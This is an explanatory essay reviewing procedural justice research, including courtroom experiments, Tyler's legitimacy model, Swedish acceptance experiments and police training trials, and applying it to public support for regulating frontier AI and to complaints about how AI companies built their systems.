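# Perceived procedural fairness and public support for governing frontier AI

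## What is procedural fairness, and what has it to do with AI?

Procedural fairness is people's judgment of how fairly someone reached a decision, whatever they think of the decision itself. Their judgment can differ from a lawyer's, since they may find a legally sound procedure unfair or be content with one that a lawyer would condemn. Procedural justice research, done mainly by psychologists, lawyers and political scientists, studies these judgments and their effects. It began in the 1970s with experiments on courtroom trials and now covers police stops, tax audits, workplaces, medicine and sport.

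Procedural fairness is relevant to AI because many critics of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, object to how companies built the systems as well as to what the systems do. They say that the companies took data without permission, struck deals in secret and consulted nobody. Governments want public support for rules on these systems. Research on courts and police gives some reason to expect that these complaints affect that support, and some reason to doubt it.

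### Process, result and desert

Two American judges, Kevin Burke and Steve Leben, write in Court Review's *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness* (2007–2008) that even first-graders object when a mother punishes a child for a broken vase without consulting a witness. Suppose the child did break the vase. The punishment is then deserved, which satisfies distributive justice, the fairness of who gets what. Outcome favorability, or how close the decision is to what the person wanted, is low because the child does not want to be punished. The procedure was unfair because the mother asked nobody what had happened. If she had asked the witness and reached the same conclusion, only the procedure would have changed. If she had let the child off without asking anyone, the child would have welcomed the result, but the procedure would have been just as careless.

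Researchers call an outcome favorable when a person gets what they want from a decision, even if what they want isn't selfish. Someone who hopes for strict limits on AI for the sake of other people's children, and gets them, has received a favorable outcome. Satisfaction also depends on what people expect. Tom Tyler, an American psychologist now at Yale Law School who did much to build the field, gives the example of a driver who expects a $20 fine for speeding (*The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*, 1984). The driver will be unhappy with $50 and satisfied with $20 or less, and neither reaction need have anything to do with fairness.

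These judgments are harder to separate in a survey than in theory. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of three decades of work, MacCoun (2005) warns that ratings of fair process may correlate with general satisfaction simply because the questions are similar. Polls about AI have the same problem, since a person who dislikes the technology may call everything about it unfair.

### The courtroom experiments

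John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, founded the field with laboratory studies that they collected in *Procedural Justice: A Psychological Analysis* (1975). They wanted to know whether the adversary trial of English-speaking countries, in which opposing lawyers present the evidence, serves justice better than the inquisitorial trial of continental Europe, in which the judge leads the questioning. Diamond and Zeisel go through the experiments one by one in their *Book Review* for the Duke Law Journal (1977).

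In one experiment, participants were accused of business espionage in a made-up case. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Each participant then had either an adversary or an inquisitorial hearing and was found guilty or not guilty. Because procedure, guilt and verdict all varied, the experimenters could distinguish liking the procedure from being pleased to win. Both the accused and the observers preferred the adversary hearing. College students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it when Thibaut and Walker offered them several kinds of hearing, although French and German courts do not work that way.

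Another experiment separately tested three features of the adversary hearing: there are two attorneys instead of one, each attorney represents one client's side, and clients choose their attorneys. Each feature raised satisfaction among the accused by the same amount, but only the presence of two attorneys made a difference among observers. This small result is somewhat relevant to AI because most of the public only observes what happens inside a handful of companies. Writers and artists whose work was used as training data are more like parties to the case, and may well care about features of the process that don't matter to observers.

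Thibaut and Walker explained the preference for adversary hearings by distinguishing process control, which is control over the presentation of evidence and arguments, from decision control, which is control over the final result. Two people who bargain keep both. If they bring in a mediator, they give up some process control but still decide for themselves. In an idealized adversary trial, they keep process control but a judge decides. Before an inquisitor who both investigates and rules, they lose both kinds of control. On this view, people want process control because, when someone else is going to decide, it at least lets them influence what that person hears.

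Diamond and Zeisel admired the ingenuity of the experiments but distrusted the conclusion that adversary trials are superior. College students may not react as other adults do. The inquisitorial hearing in the laboratory was at times, in their words, among the "parodies of the real world", since opposing lawyers also argue in European courts and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. That criticism seriously weakens the comparison of legal systems, but it does much less to weaken the finding that matters for AI, which is that people have opinions about procedures that are more than a reaction to the verdict. MacCoun reports that researchers have since found the fair process effect, the tendency to accept a decision more readily when its process seems fair, in dozens of settings and in almost every major industrial country of North America, Europe and Asia. The preference for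 adversary hearings is less widespread, and people in Asian countries tend to divide their support between adversary hearings and mediation.

### What makes a procedure fair

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal came at the subject from another side, by asking how people judge the ways in which groups allocate rewards and burdens. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice* (1988), summarizes the six criteria that Leventhal proposed:

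- Consistency: the procedure treats different people alike, and treats them alike from one occasion to the next.
- Bias suppression: the procedure keeps out favoritism and other outside influences. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, put this as a requirement that the people in charge act without self-interest.
- Accuracy: the procedure leads to decisions of objectively high quality.
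- Correctability: people have some way to get an unfair or mistaken decision put right.
- Representation: the people whom a decision affects have a part in making it.
- Ethicality: the procedure respects general standards of fairness and morality. An official who lies to get information fails here even if the decision turns out well.

Representation is the only item that also appears in Thibaut and Walker's theory. The longer list covers objections that have nothing to do with wanting control. A person may have no wish to help design a language model and still think that a company should not have taken her photographs (ethicality) or should not judge the safety of its own product (bias suppression).

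Tyler tested the combined list in a telephone survey of 1,575 Chicago residents in the spring of 1984, analyzing the answers of the 652 who had dealt with the police or courts in the previous year. Seven things independently affected how fairly they felt they had been treated: whether the authorities were trying to be fair; whether they were honest; whether they followed ethical principles; whether the citizen had a chance to state their case; the quality of the decision; the chance to correct errors; and the absence of bias. Consistency, which earlier studies had ranked first, was not among them. Tyler also found that the meaning of fairness depended on the situation, not on the kind of person judging it. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the criteria that mattered to these Chicago residents matter equally to people thinking about AI companies.

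The quality of the decision fits awkwardly among Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure because it concerns the result. By these criteria, someone who thinks that releasing a certain model was a bad decision may reasonably rate the procedure as less fair for that reason alone. Process and result are separate ideas, but people's judgments of them overlap, partly because of how procedural fairness is defined.

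### From control to standing

The psychologist E. Allan Lind and Tyler drew the early findings together in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). In that book and related work, they changed the explanation, arguing that people want to influence the result but also care about being heard and treated with dignity for other reasons. Tyler and Meares (2014) explain that people take the way legal authorities treat them as information about how those authorities see them and the groups they belong to. Being ignored is therefore an insult even when people lose nothing by it.

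A New Jersey program shows how strongly people can want a hearing. In the 1980s the state tried to relieve its courts by sending car-accident lawsuits worth up to $15,000 to informal, nonbinding arbitration. Officials expected quicker and cheaper justice. According to MacCoun, who helped to evaluate the program, cases took longer, and the share that the parties settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. Few of the cases would have gone to trial anyway, so arbitration drew people away from settlement. When interviewers asked litigants about their motives, both plaintiffs and defendants rated the chance to tell their side of the story highest, above winning or saving money. Researchers use the term "voice" for the chance to state one's view before an authority decides.

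MacCoun warns that if people value a hearing as a sign of their standing, an authority can please them with a hearing that changes nothing. A government that consults the public on AI after settling the policy might get some of the benefits of fairness without being fair, at least until people notice.

### Tyler's model: fairness, legitimacy, compliance

The best-known use of these ideas is Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which argues that people follow rules more because they see the authorities as legitimate and generally fair than because they fear punishment. Tyler calls the older view, that people respond to incentives and penalties, instrumental.

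In this model, a person deals with an authority and forms a view of how fair it was. Burke and Leben, following Tyler, say this view rests on four things: voice; neutrality, meaning unbiased officials who apply rules consistently and openly; respectful treatment; and trustworthy authorities, who seem to be sincerely trying to help. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler groups voice and neutrality as matters of how officials decide, and respect and trust as matters of how they behave toward people. A person who thinks the authority was fair sees it as legitimate and therefore feels obliged to obey it. That person then obeys even when no police are present, and may do more than the law requires.

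This is attractive to anyone who has to enforce rules on a small budget, because judges and police officers can treat everyone decently even when they cannot give everyone the result they want. But Tyler based the model on meetings between citizens and officials, and hardly anybody has met an AI regulator. In *Governing Amid Diversity* (1994), Tyler acknowledged that studies disagreed about whether the pattern extends to national institutions, but his own studies in that paper found that people's judgments of procedure influenced how legitimate they thought a national political institution was. This is encouraging for applying the model to AI, although people can judge a long-established institution by its reputation, and a new oversight body has almost none.

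### Trust, legitimacy, support, acceptance, cooperation

Discussions of AI policy often conflate several attitudes that researchers have good reason to distinguish. Trust is the expectation that a company or institution will act competently and honestly. Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people ought to follow it. *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (Tyler, 2006) describes it as a property that leads people to see an authority as appropriate, proper and just. Support means favoring a rule, while acceptance means putting up with a rule one dislikes. Cooperation means actively helping an institution, for instance by reporting problems to it.

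Suppose a government has just given a new regulator the power to delay the release of AI models. An engineer at an AI company thinks the legislature was entitled to set up the regulator and that companies ought to obey it, so she sees it as legitimate. But she doubts that its inspectors understand the technology, so her trust in it is low. She would have voted against the power to delay, yet she plans her next release around it without protest, which means she accepts the rule without supporting it. When the regulator invites employees to report safety incidents in confidence, she does not reply. A pollster would need to ask her separately whether she backs the rule, whether she obeys it and whether she would report incidents.

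Conversely, a voter might tell pollsters that she wants the strictest possible rules on AI but would not trust any official to apply them. Courts have long relied on people judging an institution separately from its decisions. Tyler's 1984 article quotes two political scientists, Walter Murphy and Joseph Tanenhaus, on people who think particular rulings are wrong or particular judges unfit, but still support the court because they respect it as impartial and competent.

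The distinction between trust and legitimacy is less settled than the definitions suggest. Bradford, Jackson and Hough (2016), in *Trust in justice*, examine what it means to trust the police and criminal courts before discussing how trust relates to legitimacy, and Jackson and Gau (2015) devote a chapter, *Carving up concepts*, to the difference. Many surveys nevertheless ask about trust and report the answers as legitimacy. This practice remains contested even for courts, according to *Trust in the (Measures of Legitimacy of) Courts* (2026), an article in Political Research Quarterly. Political scientists also often call legitimacy "diffuse support", meaning goodwill that outlasts unpopular decisions, which is different from favoring a rule.

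### Why AI does not fit the model

In a courtroom, the judge runs the hearing, announces the decision and wants the loser to comply, so the judge loses legitimacy if the hearing was unfair. With frontier AI, different bodies fill these roles. Companies chose the training data, the design and the release date, while governments and safety institutions ask for support. Safety institutions are the bodies that test, audit or oversee frontier AI, whether public, like a regulator, or independent. A process grievance is a complaint about how companies built AI or how officials approved it, rather than about its effects. Most process grievances are against companies, and Tyler's model does not explain how one organization's conduct would affect another's legitimacy.

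One way to narrow the gap is to treat the companies themselves as authorities, as the legal scholar Abiri (2026) does in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. He argues that the firms behind the leading models already govern, because the principles and guardrails they write into a model decide what large numbers of people can say and find out through it. They hold something close to public power that no public authorized, and he argues that they cannot fix this by copying public procedures. A court-like panel such as Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, can make the use of power less arbitrary, he thinks, but it cannot show why a company should have that power in the first place. He proposes moving the making of important rules into places that a political community already regards as authoritative.

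If Abiri is right, Tyler's model applies to AI companies fairly directly, and unfair conduct should reduce their legitimacy. His argument is theoretical and relies on the history of social media, and he does not test it on public opinion. It also leaves open the harder question of whether moving rules into public institutions would help. That would help only where people think better of those institutions than of the companies, which is an empirical question whose answer differs between countries and between voters.

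A large, separate literature studies whether people see decisions made by algorithms as fair. For example, Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, gave 4,250 people in Germany accounts of official decisions on refugees, daycare places and university admissions. Participants thought human decisions fairer than automated ones, though reasons tailored to the individual case closed most of the gap. That research concerns decisions made by machines, whereas the dispute over frontier AI is about people's decision to build the machines.

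### Three rival predictions

If much of the public comes to believe that AI companies behaved unfairly when they built their systems, how would that affect its view of AI governance?

People who think a company makes decisions unfairly may want more regulation, since they have reason to want someone else to make those decisions, or at least check them. The history of social media makes this somewhat plausible. Abiri notes that platforms faced intensifying regulation as the public came to question their right to set the rules for speech. If the same holds for AI, a person who learns that a company gathered its data in secret should support regulation more strongly than a person who learns only what the company's model can do.

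Distrust may instead spill over from the party that people blame for a wrong to another party, such as a regulator. People may think that officials knew about the wrong and allowed it, or that government and industry are too friendly. Tyler and Meares's point about standing suggests another route, since a public that sees companies take its work without asking, and sees no official object, could conclude that neither respects it. Demand for regulation could still rise, because the same voter can want strict rules and distrust the body that would apply them. A government would then have popular laws but little public help in enforcing them.

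The third possibility is that grievances about process make no difference once fear of harm is taken into account. Someone who expects AI to take her job, or to do something much worse, will want regulation for that reason, and if asked, she will probably also say that the systems were developed unfairly. Polls would then show that grievance and support for regulation are correlated, even though the grievance did not cause the support. Tyler found the opposite pattern among 121 defendants in traffic and misdemeanor court in Evanston, Illinois, where fairness explained attitudes toward judges and courts and the outcome of the case explained nothing more. But most of those were traffic cases, and Tyler also cites a study by Heinz in which defendants who faced severe sentences were more inclined to judge the justice of their trial by its result. For people who believe frontier AI threatens their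 livelihood or life, the stakes are much closer to a severe sentence than to a speeding fine.

Experiments can distinguish these predictions better than ordinary polls, because researchers can change what people believe and measure the effects. In a vignette experiment, the kind that Henning and Langenbach ran, researchers randomly give people different versions of a short story and then question them. One version might have a company buy its training data and another have it take the data without asking, with the model and its dangers the same in both. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers measure how much a fair process matters to people compared with safety or cost. If grievances raise demand for regulation, support for rules should be higher among people who read that the company took the data. If distrust spreads,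 those people should trust the regulator less, whatever happens to support for rules. If fear of harm explains everything, the two groups should give much the same answers.

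## Does a fair process make people accept decisions they dislike?

A fair process does make people somewhat readier to accept decisions they dislike, but for public policies the effect is much smaller than early courtroom research suggested. Any government that writes rules for frontier AI will disappoint some voters, because some will think the rules too strict and others too weak. Most of the research gives officials little reason to expect that a fair procedure would win over many of these people, although an openly rigged procedure may reduce acceptance more than a slightly fairer one increases it.

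### Control, respect and clues

If Thibaut and Walker were right that people value a hearing for the control it gives them, a hearing should add little for people who can already influence the result in another way. A small experiment in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) fits this prediction. School classes voted directly on how to spend a sum of money, and only some had the chance to discuss it first. The classes that discussed it did not see the procedure as fairer than the other classes did, presumably because everyone had a vote.

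Control does not explain everyone's reactions. *New Developments in Procedural Fairness* (2017), a digest of recent research, includes a vignette experiment in which the political scientists Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien asked 702 people about decisions that did or did not involve citizens. People who like some groups to rank above others thought involving citizens made the process fairer only if they liked the result, while people who dislike such hierarchies thought so whatever the result. This suggests that some people want a say because it may get them what they want, and others because they think everyone ought to have one.

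Lind and Tyler put more weight on respect, which people take as a sign of their standing. In a doctoral thesis, *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, Pósch (2018) tested which feeling explains why fair policing leads people to see the police as legitimate. He ran randomized experiments with online participants from the United States and Britain, and analyzed them with methods that epidemiologists use to work out how a cause produces its effect. Lind and Tyler's account suggests that the explanation is social identity, people's sense of belonging to the group that the police represent. Pósch found that a personal sense of power explained the effect and social identity did not. Fair treatment apparently made people feel less at the mercy of the police. This is closer to Thibaut and Walker's idea of control, although it concerns how powerful people feel and not whether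 they can change the result.

Both explanations fit best when people deal with decision-makers face to face. A citizen who reads that ministers consulted widely before passing an AI law has not been heard herself and has no more power than before.

Lind also worked with the psychologist Kees van den Bos on a different idea, that people use the fairness of a procedure as a clue when they can't judge its result directly. Suppose a woman receives a tax bill that looks high. She can't tell whether it is correct because she doesn't know how the tax office treated other people with similar incomes. But she knows whether the official answered her questions and explained which rules applied, so she uses that to judge the bill. On this account, the procedure should matter most when the result is hard to judge and least when people have a firm standard of their own.

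This is probably the most promising of the three explanations for AI policy, because it does not require anyone to meet an official. Few voters can say whether a particular safety test is strict enough for a new model, but they may well judge the test by who designed it and whether the company was involved. But someone who is convinced that companies should not build such models at all doesn't need such clues, and a well-run approval procedure is unlikely to impress her.

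### Twenty-eight experiments in Sweden

For a long time, few researchers measured the effect of a fair process in a way that would help a government. In 2009, Esaiasson and his colleagues reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness and found that only 52 reported experiments that changed the procedure itself. The others recorded how fair people thought a procedure was and compared that with their other attitudes. Only three of the 52 measured whether people accepted the decision.

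Esaiasson and colleagues therefore separated the procedure an authority uses from people's opinion of it, and proposed a model with four links. The arrangements for making a decision affect how fair people think the process was (link A), and perceived fairness affects how willing they are to accept the decision (link B). Outcome favorability affects perceived fairness, because people who like a decision tend to think well of how it was made (link C). Outcome favorability also affects acceptance directly (link D). An authority can change only the arrangements, so the acceptance it gains is A multiplied by B.

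An invented example shows how that product can be disappointingly small even when both links look substantial. A city wants to close its center to cars, and its officials are deciding whether to hold a public hearing first. All answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The hearing raises the average fairness rating of the procedure by 0.20, which is link A. A resident who rates the procedure completely fair is 0.40 more willing to accept the closure than a similar resident who rates it completely unfair, which is link B. Because the hearing moves people only a fifth of the way along the fairness scale, it raises acceptance by only 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.08.

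Residents who wanted the closure rate the same procedure 0.25 fairer than residents who opposed it (C), and apart from that they are 0.30 more willing to accept the decision (D). Liking the result therefore raises acceptance by 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.40, five times as much as the hearing does. If opponents start at 0.30 on the acceptance scale, a hearing brings them to 0.38, while supporters who had no hearing are at 0.70.

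A survey could easily mislead the officials. Even if the city held no hearing and everyone went through the same procedure, a pollster would still find that residents who thought the procedure fair were much more willing to accept the closure, largely because supporters of the closure would score high on both fairness and acceptance. She might then advise the city to hold hearings in future, but the city would gain only the 0.08.

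Esaiasson and his colleagues ran 27 main experiments, 18 with vignettes and nine in the field. In the vignettes, people first gave their own opinion on a proposal, usually a ban on religious symbols in local schools. They then read that a referendum, the local council or expert administrators had decided for or against it. In the field experiments, the researchers gave high school classes about $290 each, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party, and randomly assigned how each class would decide. Afterwards everyone rated on seven-point scales how fair the decision-making had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. Most participants were high school students, so the researchers added a 28th experiment, with a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults, on whether municipalities should ban begging, which was then a current political dispute.

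The results supported the separate parts of procedural justice theory. Perceived fairness was associated with greater acceptance in all 27 main experiments, and the arrangements affected perceived fairness in 19. But outcome favorability affected perceived fairness in 25 experiments and directly affected acceptance in 26. The total effect of the arrangements on acceptance, direct and indirect, was statistically distinguishable from zero in only seven experiments, while the total effect of a favorable outcome was distinguishable from zero in all 27.

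Four of the experiments, shown in the table, give an idea of the effect sizes. The totals include any effect of the arrangement that does not act through perceived fairness, so they differ from A × B.

| Comparison | A | B | A × B | Total effect of the arrangement | Total effect of a favorable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum or experts, ban on religious symbols (312 adults) | 0.285 | 0.378 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.397 |
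| Discussion or none before experts decide, class money (118 students) | 0.166 | 0.266 | 0.044 | 0.015 | 0.177 |
| Neutral or biased handling of a vote, class money (210 students) | 0.102 | 0.496 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Referendum or council, ban on begging (1,001 adults) | 0.123 | 0.467 | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.416 |

Esaiasson and his colleagues describe a favorable outcome as about twice as powerful as the decision-making arrangement, but their own estimates show a much wider gap. Across the 27 main experiments, the simple average effect is about 0.04 for the arrangement and 0.33 for the outcome. In the experiment on begging, the effects were 0.024 and 0.416, which means a referendum moved acceptance by about a seventh of a point on the seven-point scale, while getting the preferred result moved it by two and a half points.

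These comparisons also gave procedure a fairly good chance of making a difference. More than half of the experiments compared a referendum with a decision by experts or politicians, and a referendum is probably a democratic government's strongest tool for winning acceptance, though few governments can use it often. Whether experts or elected representatives made the decision rarely affected people's willingness to accept it. This casts some doubt on the idea that people would accept AI rules more readily if an expert agency wrote them instead of a legislature.

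In some classes, the experimenters made students vote again if the first result went against the option the experimenters favored. This made students less willing to accept the result, and the effect was more than half as large as that of getting their preferred outcome. The other experiments mostly compared two procedures that a reasonable person could accept. People who complain that AI companies took data without permission are alleging something more like the biased vote, so the average of 0.04 may understate how much the complaint matters to them. But the biased vote was tested in a single experiment with 210 teenagers, so it is weak evidence.

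Esaiasson and his colleagues point out other limits. They assumed that perceived fairness leads to acceptance, but people may also judge a process fair because they have already accepted its result. That would make the true value of B smaller and the case for procedure even weaker. On the other hand, they studied the acceptance of single decisions, and they allow that fair arrangements may build trust in an authority over many years even if they persuade few people to accept any one decision.

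### Following people over time

Studies that question the same people more than once are better able to detect a slow effect of that kind. In *Organizing consent*, Grimes (2006) followed residents' attitudes through a real conflict over a large land-use project. Earlier research had relied on American data and had not established that opinions about procedure cause people to see an institution as legitimate. Because she tracked residents over time, Grimes could examine whether their views of the process shaped their later attitudes. She found that these views influenced both their trust in the authority and their willingness to accept its decision.

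Grimes's findings don't contradict the Swedish experiments, which also found that perceived fairness matters to acceptance. She studied link B in a real conflict, with stakes that no vignette can reproduce, and made the important finding that perceived fairness also affects trust in the authority. But a panel study of one dispute doesn't show how much more fairly residents would have judged the authority if it had behaved differently, so a planner can't use it to calculate how much a better procedure would have increased acceptance or trust.

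There is far more research on obedience to the law, and the results are weaker. *Procedural Justice Training for Police* (Vaughn, Feigenberg and Luben, 2021), a review of the evidence for police reformers, cites several attempts to pool this research, including a meta-analysis by Walters and Bolger that combined the results of 64 studies covering the police, courts, prisons and tax offices. The average correlation between perceived fairness and legitimacy was 0.47, which is substantial. The average correlation was only 0.14 between legitimacy and compliance with the law, and 0.10 between perceived fairness and compliance. A correlation of 0.10 means that differences in how fair people find the authorities account for about 1% of the differences in how well they obey the law.

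As in the example of the car-free city, a strong link followed by a weak one produces a weak overall effect. Most of these studies also questioned people only once, so they can't show which attitude came first. When Walters and Bolger looked only at longitudinal studies, which follow people over time, the direct path from fairness to compliance disappeared, but the paths from fairness to legitimacy and from legitimacy to compliance remained. This is consistent with the indirect route in Tyler's model. However, the link from legitimacy to compliance rests on only eight longitudinal results, and Walters and Bolger saw modest signs that researchers had been less likely to publish weak findings on it.

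An earlier study by Walters, which followed a large group of young men with long records of delinquency, also raises doubt about whether seeing authorities as fair leads people to see the law as legitimate. The men's belief in the law's legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but how fair they thought the authorities were at 18 did not predict their belief in the law's legitimacy at 19. People may find an authority fair because they already respect it. If the same holds for AI, people who distrust the government will probably find fault with whatever procedure it uses to write the rules.

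### Trials with the police

In a 2017 essay, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that researchers had not shown that when the police actually treat people more fairly, people view the police differently and therefore obey the law more. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated see the police as more legitimate and report more compliance.

Tyler replied the same year, agreeing that experiments on policing were scarce but arguing that experiments and other causal research in different settings provided enough support to go ahead with reform. Workplaces and courtrooms had given similar results, and he saw no reason for the police to be an exception. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, answered that he had mistaken their point for a technical one about the lack of a randomized trial. They think people form their opinions of the police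 over a lifetime, from history, culture, neighborhood and family, so a few polite encounters can't be expected to change them much. They also doubt that fair treatment by the police has much effect on serious crime, because they think people refrain from robbery and assault mainly out of a belief that these things are wrong, which an officer's manners don't alter. They still want the police to treat people fairly for its own sake.

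The argument about serious crime applies only in part to AI. Laws against robbery have long had broad moral support, but a rule requiring a company to test a model before release has no such history. When a rule is new and its moral basis unfamiliar, people's opinion of the authority behind it might matter more. The other argument applies rather well, since opinions of government and big business also build up over a lifetime, and a consultation on AI has to compete with those opinions.

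Vaughn and colleagues describe two randomized trials in which officers followed a short, fair script during brief stops. Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues ran one of them, reported in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, at drunk-driving checkpoints in Queensland, Australia, where a standard breath test lasted about 20 seconds. Officers using the script explained why they were testing drivers. In both trials, drivers who had the fairer stop thought better of the encounter, but they thought significantly better of the police in general in only one. A single traffic stop may improve a driver's view of the officer without changing his view of the police force.

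In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), Weisburd, Telep and colleagues randomly assigned 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston either to officers with 40 hours of training in fair treatment or to officers with a half-day course on ordinary patrol tactics. Observers who did not know which officers had the longer training rode along on 129 shifts. They saw the officers with the longer training give people more of a say, act more neutrally and show more respect. Those officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and crime incidents on their streets fell by 14% relative to the other streets.

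Yet residents of those streets did not come to see the police as more legitimate, or even as fairer. They were only less likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support the assumption behind fair policing, that fair treatment makes people see the police as more legitimate. Crime fell, so something about the training probably worked, but it's hard to see how it could have worked by raising legitimacy. Calls from the public about crime also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. There are other possible explanations for the survey results. The trained officers supplied only about half of the policing on their streets, so residents kept meeting untrained ones, and during the pandemic the researchers could reach only 109 people in Houston for the final survey.

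Newer evidence concerns officers more than the public. Canales et al. (2025), in *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, randomly assigned training among 1,854 officers in Mexico City to test whether it changed their views and their conduct on the street. The training had positive effects on every measure of the procedural justice model, so police forces can teach officers to treat people fairly. Nagin and Telep's question of whether the public then obeys the law more because it respects the police more is still open.

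### Moral conviction

People who use a fair procedure as a clue to whether a result is right need that clue only if they have no better way to judge the result. The psychologist Linda Skitka has argued that moral conviction is a better way. Someone who believes that abortion is murder, or that banning it is tyranny, already feels sure which decision is right, and will think a careful hearing has failed if it reaches the other one. In terms of the Swedish model, link D becomes so strong that link B hardly matters.

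Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, tested this by mailing questionnaires to residents of Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland about two environmental issues, one of great moral importance to people and one of little. They also varied whether the procedure was fair and whether the resulting policy was cautious or accepted more risk. In Washington State, when the issue was morally important, the fairness of the procedure affected nothing they measured. The policy determined how fair people thought the process was, how much they trusted the managers and how willing they were to cooperate. When the issue was of little moral importance, a fair procedure had moderate effects on perceived fairness and trust, while the policy affected neither but had some effect on cooperation. The main results were the same in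 Switzerland.

That goes further than Skitka's argument, which requires only that people with strong convictions don't care whether a process was fair. In this experiment, people didn't see a fair process as fair when they disliked the outcome, so link A disappeared as well as link B. But the important and unimportant conditions involved different environmental issues, and other differences between those issues could have contributed to the result.

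Tyler has disputed the idea that strong moral convictions stop people from caring about fair procedure. In a 2008 critique, he and the psychologist Jaime Napier argued that people with such convictions can care about the result and still respond to how an authority reached it. The disagreement is partly about degree. If the effect of fair procedure on acceptance shrinks as conviction grows, it can look like zero in a small experiment and like a modest effect in a large one, so both sides can claim support. For a government, it makes little practical difference whether the effect among people with strong convictions is zero or small.

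How many people have such convictions about AI matters more. A voter who has never thought about model testing is like Earle and Siegrist's participants with an unimportant issue, and a fair procedure may improve her trust. It may not do so for a voter who thinks that frontier AI endangers her children, or that slowing it down will cause deaths that new medicines could have prevented. Skitka's work concerns moral convictions about results, but some critics of AI have moral convictions about the process itself, such as the belief that training a model on a writer's books without her consent is theft. There is no reason to expect that kind of conviction to make them indifferent to the process.

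### Prior trust

How much people already trust an authority also changes how process and result combine to shape their reactions. Psychologists had long found two patterns that seemed to conflict. In some studies, people who received a bad result through an unfair procedure reacted especially badly. In others, people who received a good result through a fair procedure reacted especially well. Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in decision-making authorities dictates the form of the interactive relationship*, proposed that trust determines which pattern appears, and found support for this in three studies. The first pattern appeared when trust was high, and the second when trust was low.

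They explain this by people's expectations. Someone who trusts an authority expects decent treatment and is shocked when she gets both an unfair process and a bad result. Someone who distrusts it expects the worst and reconsiders only when she gets a good result by fair means, because either one alone looks to her like an accident.

Among people who trust an authority, a fair procedure makes a bad result easier to accept, which is the classic fair process effect. Among people who distrust it, a fair procedure does little for those who dislike the result and mainly increases acceptance among those who like it. A distrusted regulator could therefore expect fair consultations to help when it adopts AI rules that people already wanted, but not when it needs them to accept rules they dislike. This finding calls for some caution, because Esaiasson and colleagues looked for an interaction between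 process and result in 27 experiments and found none. However, most of their participants were Swedish high school students judging local decisions, and the analysis did not separate participants by how much they trusted the decision-maker.

### What to expect from a national policy

The social psychologists Leung, Tong and Lind observed that most research on procedural fairness concerns decisions about one person, like an application for a building permit, rather than policies that affect millions. They suspected that procedure matters less for policies. The Swedish experiments mostly support this, so their results are a good starting point for thinking about AI legislation.

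If a government improves a procedure that most people already find tolerable, for instance by adding a consultation or handing the decision to an expert panel, public acceptance should rise by 0 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, with a rise near 4 more likely than one near 10. Getting the policy they wanted raises people's acceptance by 30 or 40 points on the same scale. The gain from procedure is likely to be close to zero among people who see the matter in moral terms. It may be larger among people who have no firm opinion and can't judge the rules for themselves, and a flagrant abuse of procedure could plausibly lower acceptance by more than 10 points. Grimes's results are more encouraging about the effect on trust in the authority over several years, but the evidence for that is thinner.

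In an encounter with one official, by contrast, fair treatment can reasonably be expected to clearly improve how people see the encounter. Even a scripted conversation at a roadside checkpoint improved drivers' opinion of how the police had treated them. In the courts that Tyler studied, defendants' sense of fair treatment explained their attitudes to judges better than their sentences did. The studies measured different things, so no single number summarizes these effects. The chance that fair treatment also improves people's view of the whole institution is about even.

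Few people will have an encounter of this kind with a body that oversees AI. Most will know it from the news and judge it mostly by whether they like its decisions. The exceptions will include engineers who report a safety incident, artists who complain about training data and residents who speak at a hearing on a new data center. These are the people whose cooperation the body most needs, so the way its staff treat them is likely to matter much more than the average effect on public opinion suggests.

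## Which complaints about how AI was built are about the process?

Two of the main complaints about how companies built frontier AI are largely about the process. Critics say that companies trained models on people's work without permission, and that a few companies took a risk on everyone's behalf without asking. The complaint that companies paid authors, artists and data workers too little is mostly about the result, and the complaint about secrecy is about both. Critics tend to make these complaints together and pollsters have rarely separated them, so it is hard to say how many people object to the process for its own sake.

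### Sorting the complaints

A complaint is about the process if it would remain even if AI turned out well and the companies compensated everyone who lost by it. For example, a novelist might complain that a language model a company trained on her books will reduce her sales. If she would be satisfied once the model had done a great deal of good and the company had paid her as much as she could have negotiated beforehand, her complaint is about the result. If she would still say that the company should have asked first, her complaint is about the process.

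The payment has to match what the author could have negotiated, because the right to refuse lets her hold out for a higher fee. She may therefore insist on permission mainly for the money. Thibaut and Walker explained the wish for control at a trial in much the same way.

Here is how the main complaints come out, with the closest of Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure.

| Complaint | What good results and payment would remove | What would remain | Criterion |
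|---|---|---|---|
| Companies trained on books and art without permission | Lost income | Companies did not ask the creators | Ethicality |
| Companies trained on personal posts without permission | Very little, since few people lost money | Companies did not ask the people who wrote them | Ethicality |
| Data workers had low pay and bad conditions | Low pay and untreated distress | Any deception about what the job involved | Ethicality |
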